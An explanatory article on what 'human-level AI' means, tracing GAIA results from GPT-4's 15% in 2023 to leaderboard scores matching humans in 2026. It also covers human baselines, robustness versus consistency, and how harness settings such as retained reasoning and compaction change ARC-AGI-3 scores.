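# Robustness, Benchmark Failures and the Meaning of "Human-Level" AI

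## What are "human-level AI", a benchmark and a tool-augmented model?

"Human-level AI" is a loose term for artificial intelligence that does as well as people, either at one task or at most of the tasks people do. To judge how close a system is, researchers usually compare its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, with the scores of people who did the same tasks. The result has depended heavily on which tasks they chose.

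In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed the model around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in the United States take before they can practise. On the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study, it scored at about the 99th percentile. Eight months later, in *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 466 more ordinary questions, this time with plugins for browsing the web, reading files and running code. One of the easier questions asked how many patients had enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The person who wrote the question found the number in eight minutes with a web browser. Across the whole set, people answered 92% of the questions correctly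 and GPT-4 answered 15%.

Newer models have shown the same unevenness. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right only about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The chapter does not say that these were the same model, so the contrast describes the field and not necessarily any single model.

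A person who can pass a bar exam can almost certainly copy a number from a web page, so an examiner has no need to check. A language model that passes the exam may still fail at the copying, and it is then unclear which result better shows how close the model is to a person. OpenAI did not claim that the exams settled this, and the same report describes GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

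### The model, its tools and its harness

A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. During training, developers adjust the model until its predictions fit a very large body of text. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way on public and licensed data, then tuned it with human feedback. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls a language model "a machine for continuing text". The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one calculation.

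A model that only continues text cannot open a web page. When Mialon and colleagues asked GPT-4 in which city some Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper had ended up, the plain model replied that it could not browse the internet. A version with a browser ran one search, read a result and gave the correct answer, Saint Petersburg.

The browser in that example is a tool, and a language model that can use such tools is a tool-augmented model. The model requests a tool by outputting text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. Separate software, called the harness, reads this text and runs the tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a prompt. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The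 loop ends when the model returns a final message with no tool call.

One GAIA question illustrates the loop. It came with an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales and asked for total food sales, excluding drinks. GPT-4 had a code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs.

1. The model's first observation, meaning the information that the harness put in front of it, consisted of the question, the file and some instructions on how to format the answer.
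2. The model wrote a few lines of Python to load the file. This was the tool call, and the interpreter ran it.
3. The result went back to the model. Its next piece of code added up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream and left out soda, so the column headings must have reached it by then.
4. The interpreter ran the sum, and the model gave $89706.00 as its final answer, which was correct.

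The model worked out that soda is a drink and the other five columns are food, which is the part that looks like thinking. But it depended on the interpreter to load the file and on the harness to pass the contents back. If the file reader had dropped the ice cream column, the same reasoning would have produced a wrong total.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external system that decides, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores information, how it recovers from failures and when it stops. Some of these decisions matter a lot on long tasks because the context window is limited. Each tool result lengthens the prompt, and after hundreds of calls it may no longer fit. Codex deals with this by replacing the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a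 benchmark for agents, checks for the same problem after each tool result. However capable the model is, it can no longer use details lost in the shortening.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness" has no single accepted definition. Some authors, it says, use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that then runs it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the two terms as synonyms. More importantly for reading test results, it points out that anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. The score therefore belongs to the whole system of model, tools and harness.

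### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs tasks, an answer key, a scorer and, if anyone is to call the result "human-level", a human baseline.

A benchmark's tasks and answer key take considerable work to prepare. For GAIA, each question's writer supplied the answer, and two other people then answered the question independently. Of 623 draft questions, 68% passed this check unchanged. GAIA's makers corrected or discarded the rest, often because a question had more than one defensible answer.

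GAIA's scorer is a small program that checks for a near-exact match with the answer key, which makes scoring quick and cheap. This also makes the answer's format part of the test. The instructions tell the model to leave out units and abbreviations unless the question asks for them, and a model that includes them anyway can lose the point even if its answer is factually correct. Matching text doesn't work when the task is to change something in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the scorer should check the database for the reservation. For software tasks, the scorer usually runs the new code against a set of tests, and for essays or conversations it may be a person or another language model.

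A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular group of people, and the choice of group can change the result a lot. For example, OpenAI estimated that GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 out of 400 was at about the 90th percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a re-analysis by Martínez, who compared GPT-4 with what he considered more representative groups and put it at the 68th percentile of people sitting the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts alone, it fell to the 15th percentile of attorneys. A reader could fairly call the same exam result far above human level or slightly below it, depending on the comparison group. GAIA's 92% human baseline comes from paid annotators based in the United States, most of them with a university degree.

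### What a percentage averages over

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, mostly by the number of steps and tools that a person needed. GPT-4 with plugins correctly answered 30.3% of the 146 easiest questions, 9.7% of the 245 in the middle and none of the 75 hardest. Its headline score, just under 15%, is the average of these figures weighted by the number of questions at each level. With more easy questions and fewer hard ones, the same model would have scored higher. People scored between 87% and 94% at every level, so their average depends much less on the mix.

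A score can also average over repeated runs. Language models produce text partly by chance, so the same system may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic points out that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. Two systems can both score 50% even if one always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. A user of the first system can learn which tasks to give it, but a user of the second has to check everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize average success rates for missing this difference, and add that an average counts a harmless formatting slip and the deletion of a user's files as one failure each.

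### Capability, breadth, robustness and consistency

Mialon and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's 15% score that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on a system showing "similar robustness as the average human does" on questions like theirs. AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. "Robustness" is also unclear, since people use it for at least three properties. A system can have one of these without the others, and all three differ from capability.

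Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, with a good harness, a sufficient budget and several tries. If an assistant completes a difficult tax return correctly once in ten attempts, the task is within its capability, even though the assistant is too unreliable to depend on for it.

Breadth is success across many different kinds of task. A good office assistant, for example, can look up a train time, add up receipts and write down what a caller said in a voice message. A program that only adds up receipts lacks breadth, even if it does so very well.

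In the strict sense, a system is robust if it still succeeds after changes that leave the task the same. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who might type "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", which a robust system treats as the same request. It also still works when a database returns its columns in a different order or a date appears in another format.

Consistency is getting the same result when nothing has changed. Suppose a customer sends a shop's automated assistant the same refund request twice, word for word, and the assistant approves it once and refuses it once. This is a failure of consistency, not of robustness, because the wording was the same both times.

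A pocket calculator is almost perfectly consistent but has very little breadth. GPT-4 in 2023 had a wide range of knowledge, but OpenAI itself described it as "not fully reliable". Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They treat all of these as independent of capability, so a system with limited abilities can be more reliable within those limits than a far more capable one.

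On these definitions, the GAIA score mainly measures breadth. The 466 questions differ widely in topic and in the tools they require, but the test does not check whether a system that answers a question correctly would still do so if the question were reworded. The GAIA paper therefore uses "robustness" in a broad, everyday sense, closer to "can cope with whatever ordinary people ask".

### Rival meanings of "human-level"

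"Human-level" and "AGI" also mean different things to different authors. Four meanings are common:

- matching an average person on a wide range of ordinary tasks, as in GAIA;
- matching experts, as in "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most tasks when each expert has a fixed time t;
- doing most of the work that people do for pay;
- learning new skills as efficiently as people do, from as little experience.

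A system could meet one of these standards but not another, and a benchmark that works well for one may be of little use for the others.

The first question is whether an AI system must be as robust as an ordinary person on simple, varied real-life tasks to be called "human-level". The second is what a test result shows about a model that works through tools. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a failure may result from an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of capability in the model. A pass needs the same scrutiny, because it may result from the harness, a lucky run or a set of tasks that happened to suit the system.

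## What did GPT-4's failure on GAIA show, and what did later successes show?

In 2023 most benchmark makers tried to stay ahead of language models by writing questions that were harder for people. Mialon and colleagues instead wanted tasks that a person would find easy to understand but tedious to carry out, because such tasks need a series of small actions with no mistakes. This is hard for an unreliable system. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its errors would finish a five-step task 77% of the time, a ten-step task 60% and a twenty-step task only 36%.

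GAIA's three levels roughly follow this idea. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, and Level 2 questions need five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 has no upper limit on either. The boundaries are loose, and the question about the acne trial is at Level 1 even though its writer took eight steps to answer it. With some of the steps combined, the writer's route was:

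1. Search Google for "nih" and open the website of the National Institutes of Health.
2. Search that site for "h pylori acne" (H. pylori is the bacterium that the trial concerned).
3. Choose "Clinical Trials" from the menu and open the matching result.
4. Check that the trial ran from January to May 2018.
5. Open the table view, scroll down to "Actual Enrollment" and copy the number, which is 90.

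None of this takes specialist knowledge, but a system can still fail by opening a similar trial or by skipping the date check. Level 3 questions have many more points where a system can go wrong. One starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The system has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the astronaut group he belonged to, look up how long each member spent in space, leave out those who never flew, and give the name and minutes of the member with the shortest time. The only accepted answer is "White; 5876", so a system that finds the right man but gets his minutes wrong receives no credit.

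### The results in 2023

Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 in several forms, along with people and a plain web search.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who checked the questions | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
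| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI did not yet let outside programs use GPT-4 with plugins, so Mialon and colleagues typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand. For each question they switched on either a mode that could run code and read files or up to three third-party plugins, based on their best guess of what the question needed. Because a general assistant ought to make that choice itself, they called the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might achieve with stable plugins that it selected automatically. They added that nobody could reproduce the result exactly, since plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

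GPT-4 scored zero at Level 3 even with this help. People had picked the tools for all 75 questions, so poor tool selection by the model cannot explain the failures, although unreliable plugins might explain some of them.

AutoGPT, an open-source harness that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, did much worse. It answered one of the 245 Level 2 questions correctly (0.4%), fewer than GPT-4 did with no tools. It took almost 12 minutes per question at that level, compared with about half a minute for GPT-4 with plugins. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the prompts and settings AutoGPT used when it called GPT-4 were to blame, but they did not test this. Both systems ran on GPT-4, so the 9-point gap at Level 2 probably came more from the software and the human help than from the model.

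The 2023 experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that GPT-4, in the harnesses available that autumn, could not reliably carry out chains of simple steps. Missing knowledge was only part of the problem, since GPT-4 without tools answered some browsing questions from memory. The experiment could not separate the model's weaknesses from those of its tools. Mialon and colleagues accepted this limitation because they thought future models might absorb some of the tools, and they wanted a test that would still apply.

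### Is 92% a fair human score?

The human score came from the people who checked the draft questions, with two checkers for each question. Mialon and colleagues counted a question as valid if both checkers gave the same answer as the question's writer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. They calculated the human score from the valid questions only.

This procedure favours the humans. If both checkers got a good question wrong, the question was dropped and their two wrong answers were not counted. The score could not have fallen below 50%, because every valid question had a correct answer from at least one of the two checkers.

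The size of the effect depends on whether the checkers tended to fail on the same questions. If their mistakes were independent and each checker had an error rate of *e*, the reported score would be 1/(1 + *e*) instead of the true 1 − *e*. A reported 92% would then mean a true score of about 91%, and the reported 87.3% at Level 3 would mean about 85%. But some questions are harder for everyone, so the checkers probably tended to fail on the same ones, which would make the true scores lower than these figures. The published statistics do not allow a better estimate.

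Some of the filtering was reasonable, because nobody should lose points on an ambiguous question, and it helps AI systems too. But about 424 of the 623 drafts passed unchanged, so around 40 of the final 466 questions must have come from repaired drafts or from elsewhere, and the human score does not cover them.

Mialon and colleagues wrote about the robustness of "the average human", but nearly all of their annotators must have had a degree (61% had a bachelor's, 26% a master's and 17% a doctorate, which adds up to slightly more than 100%). The annotators were also paid, and they knew their answers would be compared with a key. The 92% is a reasonable estimate for educated people who are paying attention, but the study didn't measure average people.

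### From 15% to 93%

GAIA's makers published the answers to 166 questions so that developers could practise, and withheld the answers to the other 300. (Later users count 165 and 301.) Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable, because an agent with a web browser may find the published answers.

Progress was slow at first and then very fast. *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, a page by Red Cell Partners, an investor in the AI company Trase, reports that Trase led the leaderboard in September 2024 with 35.55%. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that browses for up to half an hour before writing a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the agent scored 67.36% on GAIA with a single attempt per question, and 47.6% at Level 3, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Combining 64 attempts per question raised the overall score to 72.57%.

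OpenAI did not say which questions it used. Weighting its scores for the three levels by the mix of levels in the public set gives exactly 67.36%, so it almost certainly used the public questions, as Red Cell Partners also points out. OpenAI reported in a footnote that the answers had "widely leaked online", so it had blocked several websites. Trase later scored 66.78% on the held-out questions, close to Deep Research's score but on a cleaner test.

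*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) reports that its agent scored 75.2% on GAIA's public questions and 67.1% on the held-out ones. The two sets have almost the same proportions of easy and hard questions, so those proportions cannot explain the 8-point gap. Leaked answers or tuning on the public set could explain it, but with so few questions, the gap is also just within what chance might produce.

Researchers at Princeton University took a more controlled approach with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in the same harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests of 14 models on the public GAIA questions. As of January 2026, the best result on the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page was 64.85%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result had risen to 74.6% by October 2026. Rabanser and colleagues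 used the same harness for their reliability study. In June 2026, the leaderboard's reliability page, *Benchmark*, listed accuracies between 12.9% and 79.2% for 15 agents.

Scores went much higher on Hugging Face's official *GAIA Leaderboard*, which uses the held-out questions and lets developers build whatever harness they like. Steel.dev's list of agent benchmark results had two entries tied at 92.36% in April 2026. One of them, from Alibaba Cloud, combined six families of models from different companies. In June, a small vendor announced 93.36%, or 281 of 301 questions, in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). By its own count, the system answered 91 of 93 questions correctly at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3. The official leaderboard confirms the overall score, dates it to 3 June 2026 and still listed it at the end of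 July.

The system scored a little over one percentage point higher than people, but the result is best read as a tie. The 301 questions are a small sample of those GAIA's makers might have written. With 281 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to about 96%, and the human score of 92% falls well inside it. The human score is itself uncertain and comes from a partly different set of questions. The new leader's margin over the two April entries was only three questions.

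Top leaderboard scores also call for caution because developers learn from each submission whether their last change helped, even when the answers are secret. Steel.dev lists four versions of one agent, JoinAI, whose scores rose from 86.71% to 89.04%, 90.03% and 90.7%. Red Cell Partners says that Trase found and fixed cases its agents had missed on earlier tests because of network errors. Some of these fixes would improve any agent, but others might help only on GAIA, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Hugging Face has closed its leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative".

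### Better models or better harnesses?

To separate the contributions of models and harnesses, researchers need to run the same model in different harnesses and different models in the same harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did both, with five models and three harnesses on the public Level 1 and 2 questions. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting data. In the simplest harness, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools in a single loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

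Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% at Level 2 in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap shrinks to 14 points. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may explain some of the gap. The choice of harness mattered much less for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with gaps of 4 points at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2.

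Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. The Claude models fitted this prediction at Level 1 once the faulty runs were removed, but not at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap.

The Princeton results are equally uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set to reason at length, scored 64.24% in Princeton's own general-purpose harness and 35.76% in the other harness the team tested. Claude Opus 4, without extended reasoning, did better in the other harness, scoring 57.58% there and 30.30% in Princeton's. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both. Most of these figures come from a single run, and differences this large may partly reflect faults in how a harness handled a particular model. Even so, they show that switching harnesses doesn't change every model's score by the same amount.

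But harnesses can't explain most of the progress since 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% at Level 2 in one of Starace's harnesses, and given the gap of 6 points, it scored at least about 76% in its worst one. GPT-4 with plugins scored 9.7% at Level 2, even with people choosing its tools. Newer models therefore get most of the way to the human score even in a plain loop. The comparison is imperfect, because Starace used only public questions, whose answers had leaked, and nobody in these studies ran the 2023 version of GPT-4 in a 2026 harness. Still, leaked answers would have to account for an implausibly large share of the improvement to change the conclusion.

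The last 10 or 15 points look different, because almost all the systems above 90% combine several models with heavy engineering. CustomGPT.ai used Claude for reasoning, Google's Gemini for images and OpenAI's models for some other work. Its harness checks each action and output and tries up to seven ways to fetch a web page, so a dead link does not end the task. The company says it trained no model and spent about $30,000 over five months, mostly on engineers' time. It credits the harness for the result, but it has a commercial interest in doing so and gives no score for the same models in a simpler harness. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), another company's study of its own product, estimates that the product's harness adds about 15 points, but the baseline is an estimated 60% for a model with basic tools, not the result of an actual run.

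The line between model and harness is also becoming less clear. OpenAI trained Deep Research on tasks that required a browser and a code interpreter, rewarding it when it succeeded. The model learned to plan searches and to backtrack when one failed, behaviors that a developer in 2023 would have tried to program into the harness.

### Partial and full automation

Mialon and colleagues argued that the last few percentage points matter in practice, because a system with a 1% error rate and one with a 0% error rate may look almost identical on a test but lead to "two fundamentally different paradigms". Automation is only partial if a person must stay involved to catch the 1% of errors, whereas a system that makes none can run unsupervised. They gave self-driving cars as an example of a technology held back by occasional, unpredictable failures. They also claimed that solving GAIA requires full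 automation, because the test accepts no approximate answers.

The first part of this argument is strong. The leading system in June 2026 got 20 of 301 questions wrong, or about one in fifteen. A user who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check all 301, and would have to check almost as many if only three were wrong. Most of the saving in labour comes only when the system is accurate enough for its answers to go unchecked, or when it can reliably flag the doubtful ones.

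The claim about GAIA is weaker, because a system that answers one question exactly may still make errors across many. A test of this size can hardly distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0%. A system that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly, so even a perfect score would not show that it can work without a person present.

The argument also sets a standard that people do not meet. GAIA's annotators made mistakes on about 8% of their answers, and employers routinely let one person look up a figure without asking a second to confirm it. Employers accept some errors because most do little harm and the person can be held responsible for the serious ones. Zero errors is therefore too strict a definition of human-level performance, though it may be the right requirement for some jobs, such as driving without supervision.

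### Did success refute the claim about AGI?

Mialon and colleagues wrote that the arrival of AGI "hinges on" average human robustness. This makes robustness a necessary condition for AGI but not a sufficient one, so an AI that scores highly on GAIA without being AGI does not refute the claim. Only an AI that clearly deserved to be called AGI and still failed on questions like GAIA's would refute it.

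The same paper makes the bolder claim that a system able to solve GAIA "would arguably be a competent General AI", a grade on a scale that Morris and colleagues had recently proposed. By 2026 several systems had matched the human score. We should therefore either be willing to call those systems competent general AI or conclude that GAIA was never sufficient evidence.

The second option fits the design of the test better. GAIA asks a system to find and combine information, and the only action it requires on a website is clicking, with no forms to submit or meetings to book. Every question is in English and includes enough detail to have exactly one answer, whereas real users often don't say exactly what they want. Mialon and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and warned against treating GAIA as "an absolute general proof" of an assistant's success. CustomGPT.ai, despite its interest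 in promoting its result, also says that the result does not amount to AGI or show that the system is better than people in general. The successor test on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* adds some of what was missing, including ambiguous requests, changing surroundings and deadlines.

A defender of the original claim could also reply that the leaderboard never tested robustness in the strict sense, so nobody has yet met the condition. Qi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They made 378 slightly altered versions of the public questions and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score fell from 76.4% on the originals to 59.5% on the new versions. One would expect such a drop if the agent had seen some of the original answers, or if its success depended on details that should not have mattered.

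It is not clear how much of this 17-point drop is real. The changes altered the correct answers, so these were new questions of the same type, not rewordings. Qi and colleagues produced the new answer key by having another AI agent, Co-Sight, vote several times on each question, and they corrected the errors they found. A version of Co-Sight scored 87% on the official leaderboard. If Co-Sight also got about 13% of the altered questions wrong and nobody caught the errors, the faulty key alone would lower the tested agent's score by about 10 points. The voting and corrections should have reduced that effect, but Qi and colleagues say they cannot guarantee every answer. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that 76.4% measures a stable ability, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

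The 2023 failure was good evidence that products of the time, such as GPT-4 with plugins, could not be trusted with multi-step errands, but it was a poor guide to how long that would last. The Level 3 score rose from zero to nearly half in fifteen months, and the overall score reached the human level in about two and a half years. Mialon and colleagues had correctly expected improvement "in the coming months and perhaps years" and seen great potential in giving models tools. They had also written that the test would probably decay as its answers leaked into training data or its web pages disappeared, and by February 2025 OpenAI was already blocking websites with leaked answers.

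## When a model with tools fails a test, what has failed?

GPT-4's score of zero on the hardest GAIA questions depended on the model, its plugins, the harness, a limited budget and a strict scorer. We can call this combination a setup, and each test result describes one setup.

People use test results for models with tools to support two different claims. One is that the model can succeed in some setup, which is a claim about capability. The other, much stronger claim is that it succeeds in every reasonable setup, which also requires robustness to changes in its surroundings. A failure in one reasonable setup refutes only the stronger claim, just as a driver who stalls a borrowed car shows that she can't drive every car well, not that she can't drive. A success in one setup proves the weaker claim but doesn't show how the model would do in other setups.

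"Some setup" needs a restriction, or the claim is trivial. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, has published a harness that scores 100% on a set of public games by replaying human players' moves. Any model would "succeed" with it. Success in a setup is evidence about the model only to the extent that its builders left the problem for the model to solve.

Repeated failures can be evidence of inability. Elicitation means trying different prompts, settings, tools and harnesses to get a model to show what it can do. Suppose a model would succeed in half of all reasonable setups. It would fail in one randomly chosen setup half the time, but in all five independently chosen setups only about 3% of the time. Five failures would then be good evidence that the model succeeds in far fewer than half. But evaluators often reuse the same harness or settings, so a single fault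 can spoil all five tests.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much one model's score can vary between setups. It consists of 135 short games, 25 of them public. The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, used static puzzles, but in these games the player has to act to discover the rules.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells on each turn and then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses one game with a bucket that the player can turn and dip in paint. The player has to discover both actions and then use them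 to copy a pattern in the top-left corner.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. It scores zero for a level it never finishes. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. A cap limits the credit an AI gets for using fewer actions than the human baseline.

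To save money, the foundation stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level finished at that point is worth 4%. A system would score 4% overall if it solved every level of every game just before the cut-off, or if it matched people on the first level of three games in five and solved nothing else. These two systems would have very different abilities, but you could only see the difference by replaying their moves.

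When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official results with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. All four played in the same minimal harness with the same short prompt, and the foundation provided no tools.

The foundation's early tests had already shown that such scores could depend on the harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another public game, it scored 0% both ways. The model could therefore read the grid and plan moves well enough to win at least one game on which it had scored nothing, but the harness did not help on every game. *ARC-AGI-3* draws both conclusions, and gives the uneven results as a reason to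 keep specially engineered harnesses out of the official ranking.

### Two settings that tripled a score

By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled the company, because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a much longer game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the records of play and found two features of the official harness that made it hard for the model to learn.

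One was whether the harness kept the model's reasoning between turns. Before it replies, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning to interpret the game and plan ahead. The official harness discarded this text after every action. On the next turn the model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. With retained reasoning, the private text stays in the conversation.

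The other was the treatment of long histories. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the official harness deleted the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most about 42 grids. By move 100, the model would have lost the early experiments that revealed what the keys do. With compaction, which Codex also uses, the model works from a summary, so it can keep what it learned after the details are gone.

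When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing about one sixth as much text. With those two settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and it didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the model and the games were the same in both runs, and a 25-point difference is too large to dismiss as a quirk of one game. The result is strong evidence that the 7.8% score understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could learn.

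It is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 earned its score on private games and in a different harness. The choice of games matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. The foundation has also contradicted itself about which games are harder. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder.

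In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction are settings of this kind.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features that the model's developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how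 much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
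| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter produced a higher score at a lower cost in every row. The gains ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 points at low effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness.

The 96.7% result came with effort set to none, when the model should have little or no private reasoning to retain. The gain at this setting therefore probably came mostly from compaction, or from some other difference between the harnesses. This is a guess, because the foundation has not published a test of each feature on its own.

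Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is hard to explain. By policy, the foundation bases each score on a single run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. For the same reason, the 99.9% at high effort is not clearly better than the 98.6% at maximum effort.

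Astra's progress over GPT-5.6 Sol was real but easy to exaggerate. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and most of that gain came from the model. The memory features alone could not have produced the 99.9%, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help in July and reached only 38.3%, although that was on the public games.

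A developer can also make elicitation look better than it is by trying many settings and publishing the best result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing". According to TNW, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.99%. That change hardly matters when every setting scores above 96%, but on a test where scores range from 17% to 63% depending on the setting, the choice of which score to publish could decide what readers believe about the model.

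### Is it fair to take away a model's memory?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because differences in score are easier to attribute to the models when they all use the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. This defense reflects a reasonable worry that engineers can put so much of their own intelligence into an elaborate harness that the test measures their abilities rather than the models'.

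OpenAI replies that developers should test models the way companies deploy them. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and Codex keep. A harness that discards this reasoning tests the models in a setup that OpenAI recommends against.

OpenAI is right that a common interface is not automatically neutral. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct, on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. It reports that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Using either harness for every model would therefore have favoured one company. But if each company chooses its own settings, the test compares whole products. The foundation now avoids having to choose by publishing both results.

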